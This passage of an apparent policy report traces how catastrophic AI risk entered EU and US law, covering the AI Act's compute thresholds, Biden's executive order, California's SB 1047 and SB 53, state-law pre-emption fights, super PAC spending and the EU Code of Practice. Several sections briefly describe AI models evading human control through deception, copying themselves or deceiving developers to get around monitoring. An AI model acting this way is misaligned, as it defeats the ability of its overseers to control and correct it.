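The negotiators made it easier for a model to fall into the upper tier and lightened the duties in the lower one. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

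### What counts as a systemic risk

Bankers use "systemic risk" for the danger that one failure brings down many institutions. The AI Act gives the term a different meaning, and AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the text in an American database of AI laws, contains the definition. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
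- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread on a large scale along the supply chain.

This definition is much wider than catastrophic risk. A model that helped terrorists to cause a pandemic could qualify as a systemic risk, but so could a model that marked down older applicants, if thousands of employers used hiring tools built on it, because of the effect on fundamental rights. The Spanish draft of the definition referred to national security, public policy and public health, while the law refers to fundamental rights and public security.

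Neither definition mentions loss of control, but recital 110 of the final Act does. Its examples of systemic risks include help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and disinformation. The recital also refers to unintended problems of control that arise when a model does not act as people intend. It uses the word "alignment", researchers' term for the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions.

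The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", and its wording about control closely follows the declaration that national governments and the EU signed at the Bletchley summit in Britain five weeks before the deal.

This passage is only in a recital, as was Delvaux's 2016 warning, which introduced a request for a law on liability. But recital 110 explains the term "systemic risk", on which binding duties depend. The European Commission has since confirmed this reading in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which name loss of control over a model among the systemic risks. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce such risks.

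### The computing threshold

Officials need a way to identify these models, preferably before something goes wrong. They cannot list in advance everything a model might be able to do, so lawmakers chose to measure the computation used in training, which is easier to count. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the provision, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

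Developers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

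Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold. The parameter and token counts are close to those that the American company Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

The formula also matches the European Commission's own example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gave 7.5 × 10^22 operations as the compute needed to train a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens.

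| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 therefore made a large difference. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the final threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Under the Spanish draft it would have needed about 1.1 trillion, so the 400-billion-parameter model would have been below the threshold.

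The European Commission later added a lower threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it.

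Counting training operations is useful because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which a company can estimate before training ends. But the count measures what goes into a model, while the law is meant to address what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The count also leaves out the computing that a finished model uses to answer a question, though many models can solve harder problems by using more of it. The European Commission calls training computing "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

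Under the Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that stays below it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold should capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making at the time, and the list could change as the technology advanced and society adapted. The threshold was still 10^25 in the legal text of July 2026, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

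### The duties and their limits

A company whose model has systemic risk must notify the Commission. Its main duties beyond the basic ones are then to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. Open-source developers lose their exemption from some of the documentation rules if their model is in this tier. Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. National authorities supervise most of the AI Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

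These obligations also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. But they leave gaps, including some that matter most for catastrophic risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a company lost control of an experimental model that it never meant to sell, the AI Office might have no authority over it.

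The definition of a "serious incident" is also narrow. It requires a result such as death, serious damage to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. On a plain reading, a model that escaped its developers' control for a day but did no damage would not qualify, although aviation safety engineers learn a good deal from comparable near misses.

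### Policy window or technical addition?

The best-known explanation is that ChatGPT opened a policy window. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's proposal, gave a version of it to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025, and Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts it. In his account, the chatbot created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The terms of the Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted a law to show voters before then. Silicon Continent, a blog critical of EU regulation, concludes that lawmakers attached a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished bill when they should have started a separate process.

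The account fits Kingdon's theory well. ChatGPT supplied the problem, the approaching elections created political pressure, and officials already had two years of drafts on general-purpose systems to work from. The evidence for the cause also doesn't depend on the law having passed. The strongest evidence is the Council's position of December 2022, adopted before ChatGPT had any influence. Governments were then ready to accept high-risk rules, to be adapted later by the Commission, for systems that someone might put to a high-risk use. A year later they accepted binding duties for the models themselves.

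Mazzini is not a neutral witness, however. He was recalling changes to his own draft two years after they were made, and by then he doubted whether the EU should have regulated AI technology at all. He also treats the shock of ChatGPT and the fear of catastrophe as one thing, though people could want rules for chatbots because of copyright, disinformation or cheating in schools without thinking about extinction.

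The rival explanation is that catastrophic risk entered the Act as a technical addition with little public debate. No prominent figure has argued for this view as Mazzini has for the other, but the Spanish presidency's note comes close to it. Spain described its text as a compromise prepared "at technical level" that merged two positions with the same concerns. The note, which had restricted circulation, presented the new tier as a matter of computing thresholds, supply chains and codes of practice. That November, the public debate was mostly about whether Europe should regulate foundation models at all, and how doing so would affect European companies.

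The technical explanation is also incomplete. Sorting models by the computing used to train them makes little sense unless more powerful models bring new dangers. The Spanish draft openly relied on this premise. It justified the category of systemic risk by saying that people may not know or understand a model's outputs when developers release it. Officials would probably not have written such a substantive claim about AI into the Council's 2021 drafts.

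The evidence supports the policy-window account of the decision to regulate models directly and the technical account of the references to control and alignment. Negotiators took those references largely from an international declaration and put them in a recital. Von der Leyen's speech may have made such language more respectable, but there is no sign that it changed the text. The published drafts do not show who asked for the passage on control or whether anyone objected.

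## How did catastrophic AI risk become a political issue in the United States?

American politicians talked about losing control of AI more openly than the negotiators in Brussels, but wrote much less federal law about it. On 16 May 2023, four weeks before the European Parliament adopted its amendments on foundation models, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by another program in an imitation of his voice. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that the remarks dealt with present harms, namely misused personal data, disinformation and inequality.

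Blumenthal raised catastrophic risk by quoting Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, the retired psychology professor Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

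His proposals were more specific. He wanted an agency to license the most capable models, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself, and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Industry groups were making the same request in Brussels. Congress has not created a federal AI agency, though according to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who supported one included the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

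### The doomsday forum

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so he arranged nine closed "Insight Forums" for senators in the autumn of 2023. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists the topics he announced, which ranged from copyright to "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

The doomsday forum took place on 6 December, the day the last trilogue on the AI Act began. The first hour was for long-term risks and the second for possible solutions, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023). The guests included an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to Axios (2023), they also included a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the technology director of the AFL-CIO trade union federation.

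Participants in the Senate's AI Insight Forum disagreed about whether catastrophic AI risk was a problem. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued in his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that it was misleading to claim AI developers are playing God. Attendees told the Washington Examiner that the panel was clearly divided over existential risk (*‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*). In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said participants agreed that unchecked AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks", but this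 did not commit them to any action.

In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left the drafting of safety laws to congressional committees. No general AI law followed. One of the few federal statutes on AI harms, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

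In Kingdon's terms, 2023 was probably a policy window that closed without Congress acting. ChatGPT had made the problem visible, and senators of both parties wanted to act. But they had only ideas from testimony, whereas EU lawmakers already had a bill they could amend. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law in September 2023, but it never came to a vote. The lack of a draft bill was only part of the reason, since the House of Representatives was so divided that autumn that it removed its Speaker.

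### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 without waiting for Congress to act. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under the order, any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

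The order defined the models of concern by three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control appeared in the order's main text, whereas the AI Act mentions it only in a recital. Most of the order dealt with other issues, including discrimination, privacy, workers and visas for skilled immigrants.

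The order only required the companies to report, and officials could not use it to stop a release. Its legal basis was weak because Congress had never voted on it. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended after less than 15 months. The department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test models, but removed "safety" from its name.

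### California's SB 1047

The first American bill to make developers responsible for preventing a catastrophe, and to reach a governor, came from California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a version of it
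- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models and that the federal government should make such rules. OpenAI's position was hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a stricter licensing system. Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits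 probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wrote that such a law could give people a "false sense of security".

His point about small models is fair, since training computation is a rough guide to danger, but it supports covering more models rather than none. His point about settings relies on the same assumption as the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not account for dangerous abilities in the models themselves.

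### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 omits the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious danger.

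SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by evading the control of its developer or user. Companies also have to report some incidents in which nobody is hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no equivalent.

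New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits start in 2028.

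All this attention has arguably achieved little. Congress has created no licensing agency, Biden's order has been revoked, and Newsom vetoed the strictest bill. The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to describe their precautions and report failures. Neither sets a minimum safety standard or lets an official block a release. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, while fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 per cent.

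The critics are right that the state laws demand little, but attention to catastrophic risk in the United States has still produced binding law, which applies to the companies that build the leading American models. California can now fine a company for ignoring its published safety framework, which before 2026 was only a promise. The next president cannot revoke a state law by executive order. The state laws also address catastrophic risk more directly than the AI Act does, although the Commission has stronger enforcement powers.

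### The fight over state laws

Since 2025 the industry has put most of its effort into getting the federal government to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Much of the resistance came from people who wanted to keep state laws on child safety and on fake recordings of musicians, and from Republicans who objected to the federal government overruling their states, so the vote was not about catastrophic risk.

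Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws over the following year was a statute.

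Federal pressure could still matter. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was also a Republican, and a state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it then died in the state senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

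Colorado also weakened its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems before a court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The governor and local businesses had wanted changes from the start, so the weakening was not due only to federal pressure.

The case for a single national rule is partly practical. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, the parent body of CCIA Europe, told a panel in December 2026 that states might define AI products differently and that the confusion would hurt small firms most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the association's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few of those laws concern catastrophic risk. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Fiefia told the same panel that the federal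 government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. This division makes sense, provided that Congress addresses those risks, because the harm from a model that escapes its developer's control would not be confined to one state.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would freeze state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers objected in a letter. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, was narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the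 California, New York and Illinois laws.

### Money in the 2026 elections

By then the dispute had reached election campaigns. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light federal rules. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. The founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to oppose the industry's critics and support its allies. A rival network that supports stricter regulation, Public First, followed within months. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's parent organisation.

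Both networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. The news site Transformer tracks their reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law. The totals below come from four of its pages: *Think Big* (2026), *Building the Future* (2026), *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Those for American Mission come from a similar tracker, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

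| Committee | Network | Spent on federal races | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future (Democrats) | $18.8 million | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| American Mission | Leading the Future (Republicans) | $16.3 million | about $2.7 million for Darline Graham |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future (data centres) | $2.5 million | $2.5 million for Darline Graham |
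| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First (Democrats) | $18.5 million | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First (Republicans) | $7.9 million | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz |

The networks' full spending was higher than the FEC totals, which leave out state races, transfers to other committees and advertising that does not tell people how to vote. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

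Neither side was fully open about its money. The non-profit behind Public First does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for passing money to super PACs, which normally have to name theirs. Anthropic barred the use of its first $20 million to influence federal elections. On the other side, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had hidden what they bought by paying through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

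### The race in Manhattan

Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, where the June primary would in effect decide the seat. Leading the Future made him its main target. Public First responded with almost twice as much money, and the two sides together spent about $23 million on his candidacy. Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to 35 with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

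Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner was no friendlier to the group. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin was on Bores's side, and the $15 million spent in Bores's favour must also have helped. The race was an expensive failure for Public First, accounting for about 81 per cent of its Democratic committee's spending on federal candidates.

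The attack also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

### What voters heard

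Much of the advertising did not mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement. Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. These sums show how much AI companies and their investors care about regulation, but are a poor measure of how much voters heard about AI risk.

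It is also hard to tell from the results whether voters supported AI regulation. Of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 whom Public First backed. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. In South Carolina, where the network took a real risk, its candidate, Senator Darline Graham, lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules even though Leading the Future supported him with more than $2 million in the race for governor of Florida.

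Voters were thinking about AI, though not mainly about catastrophe. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question does not separate fear of losing control of AI from anger about data centre construction. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two Democrats who unseated Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio had drawn on voters' unease about data centres. Extinction also came up when Jon Ossoff, after winning re-election to the Senate in Georgia, complained that technology tycoons were building bunkers while warning that their own AI might wipe out humanity.

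The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed a caucus on AI safety. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws, and wants developers to disclose and audit the use of AI systems to build better ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so the bill will need at least four Republican votes to end debate. It will then need the signature of the president, who set up a task force to fight state AI laws.

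## Why did competitiveness displace safety in Brussels after 2024?

In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about human extinction from AI. She also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to write a report on Europe's competitiveness. His report appeared a year later and influenced the Commission's AI policy far more than the warning did.

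### The Draghi report

Draghi treated AI mainly as a way to make European firms more productive. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), he argued that the EU's divided market keeps companies small and that small companies are slow to adopt new technology. In 2023, 30 per cent of large businesses in the EU had adopted AI, compared with 7 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. He also blamed regulation, arguing that only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, could afford to comply, and that young technology firms might decide not to operate in Europe at all.

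One of Draghi's examples was the AI Act. Tech Policy Press quotes his complaint that the Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing threshold that some state-of-the-art models already exceed. The objection is strange because lawmakers chose the threshold to catch state-of-the-art models. It also has little to do with small firms. Draghi cited an estimate that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and a company that can pay for that can also pay for safety tests. His case was stronger for ordinary businesses that want to use AI. He proposed a plan to bring AI into ten industries faster and an exemption for small companies from rules that only large ones can follow.

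National leaders took up the report within weeks. In October 2024 the European Council asked all EU institutions to act on it, and on 8 November, in Budapest, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has since proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several existing laws at once. They cover subjects from farming to defence.

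The shift to competitiveness was agenda-setting from above, in Princen and Rhinard's sense, and AI was only a small part of it. The AI Act came up for revision, along with the rules on chemicals and cars, because businesses found them burdensome, so nobody had to argue that AI had become safer.

### The Paris summit

The change was visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was a successor to the Bletchley summit, where governments had met 15 months earlier to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. The Week's *The AI arms race* cites Politico's Pieter Haeck, who found only three mentions of safety in the summit's declaration. The signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and promised to keep working on risks to the reliability of information. Most of the text covered other topics, such as wider access to AI, jobs and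 energy use.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The Week links both refusals to the demand that AI be "open" and "inclusive", but the British government also complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security, so it refused partly because the declaration did too little to address risk.

US vice-president JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also warned European governments that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a terrible mistake. Von der Leyen said Europe was "open for AI and for business". She still believed AI was advancing fast, and in May she said she expected it to approach human reasoning within a year, but she now used such forecasts to argue for different spending.

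Vance's speech can't explain the declaration, because officials had circulated the text to EU governments on 7 February, four days before he spoke (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). European companies had their own reasons to want to move the discussion away from safety. Mügge and Saari (2025) report in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* that industrial firms pledged 150 billion euros of investment around the summit, while technology executives discussed with heads of state how to create "a drastically simplified AI regulatory framework".

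### The liability directive

On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal addressed a question the European Parliament had raised five years earlier, about who should pay when a robot hurts someone.

The directive would have made it easier for victims to win in court. Suppose a company ignored its legal duties when it built a hiring program, and the program then rejected a qualified applicant. The applicant would normally have to prove that the company's fault led to the rejection, which is very hard to do from outside. The directive would have let a court order the company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant showed that the company was at fault and that this had probably affected the program's output, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the rejection unless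 the company disproved it.

Victims have some recourse under a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026. But the law deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Critics suspected that it was giving in to Washington. Mügge and Saari think the Commission could not find enough supporters, and call the withdrawal a sign of "dissensus, not consensus". Their explanation is more convincing, since the proposal had been stuck for more than two years and the Commission's annual programme takes time to prepare. Fear of an American reaction may still have made the decision easier.

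### The fight over the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to the Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They missed the deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

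Much of the argument was about which risks every developer would have to assess. Fortune compared the drafts in March 2025:

- The first draft listed both large-scale disinformation and large-scale discrimination.
- The second no longer mentioned disinformation by name, but kept discrimination and large-scale manipulation, such as interference in elections.
- The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that developers could consider if they wished.

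Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic" and that they had never meant these assessments to be voluntary. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Fortune that he saw American pressure behind the change. He thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough".

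The lawmakers were defending protections against present harms. The experts had cut such harms from the list of risks that developers had to assess, but the third draft still required them to assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

American officials wanted much larger cuts. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the code as it stood. The Commission adopted the code three months later and kept the safety chapter.

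### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four risks that a developer must always assess:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on computer networks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, so the protesting lawmakers got part of what they wanted. A company has to consider whether its model could cause mass discrimination, but it does not automatically have to carry out a full assessment.

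A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework with measurable limits on the risk it will accept. Before it releases a model, it works out how each kind of harm could happen and tests the model for the relevant abilities, for example by measuring how much it helps non-experts with a dangerous task. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with its limits. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may release the model only when every risk is within the limits, and it must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

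In most cases outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The promise not to release a model that fails its tests goes further than anything in the Californian or New York laws. But each company sets its own limits, and a reckless company could set lax ones. The public will also see little of the process, because developers have to publish summaries only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the EU market.

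Most of the large Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, and the main Chinese companies had not signed by January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the commitments on loss of control but not those on copyright and transparency. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act.

European leaders had largely stopped talking about catastrophic risk by the time the code appeared. Yet the code covers loss of control in much more detail than anything the EU produced in 2023, when von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement.

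### From "clock-stop" to Digital Omnibus

The code settled what the developers of the largest models had to do. The main rules for companies that made or used high-risk systems were not due until August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act (Euronews, 2025). A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause.

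In September the executives gained a more influential ally when Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules until people better understood their drawbacks. He no longer singled out the rules for the largest models, as he had in 2024, and said that the codes of practice had "clarified responsibilities".

Draghi also wanted regulators to assess models after release, based on their actual abilities and demonstrated risks. This could work for a program that wrongly rejects loans, because a regulator can find the error and make the bank correct it. It is a poor method for catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe might happen before the model has demonstrated any danger.

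Two months later the Commission gave way, and its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 included a bill to delay the high-risk rules. The official reason was that the standards bodies were late with the Act's technical details and many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Firms would have had to obey the rules without an agreed way to show that they did. The Commission proposed starting the rules once it had confirmed that the standards and other help were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

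### The failed trilogue

EU governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026. They replaced the Commission's movable start date with fixed dates and, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*, added a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament adopted its own amendments on 26 March. The governments and the Parliament both accepted a delay, so a quick agreement looked likely.

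Instead, what was meant to be the final trilogue collapsed that spring after hours of talks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which summarises press reports, describes a dispute over machines and medical devices. The centre-right in the Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted these products to be covered only by their own industries' safety laws. Several governments and the centre-left wanted to keep them under the AI Act.

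German chancellor Friedrich Merz had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his coalition was divided. The day before the talks, Social Democrats in the German parliament sent their European colleagues a letter headed "VERY URGENT!". They warned that separate rules for each industry would be inconsistent, leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

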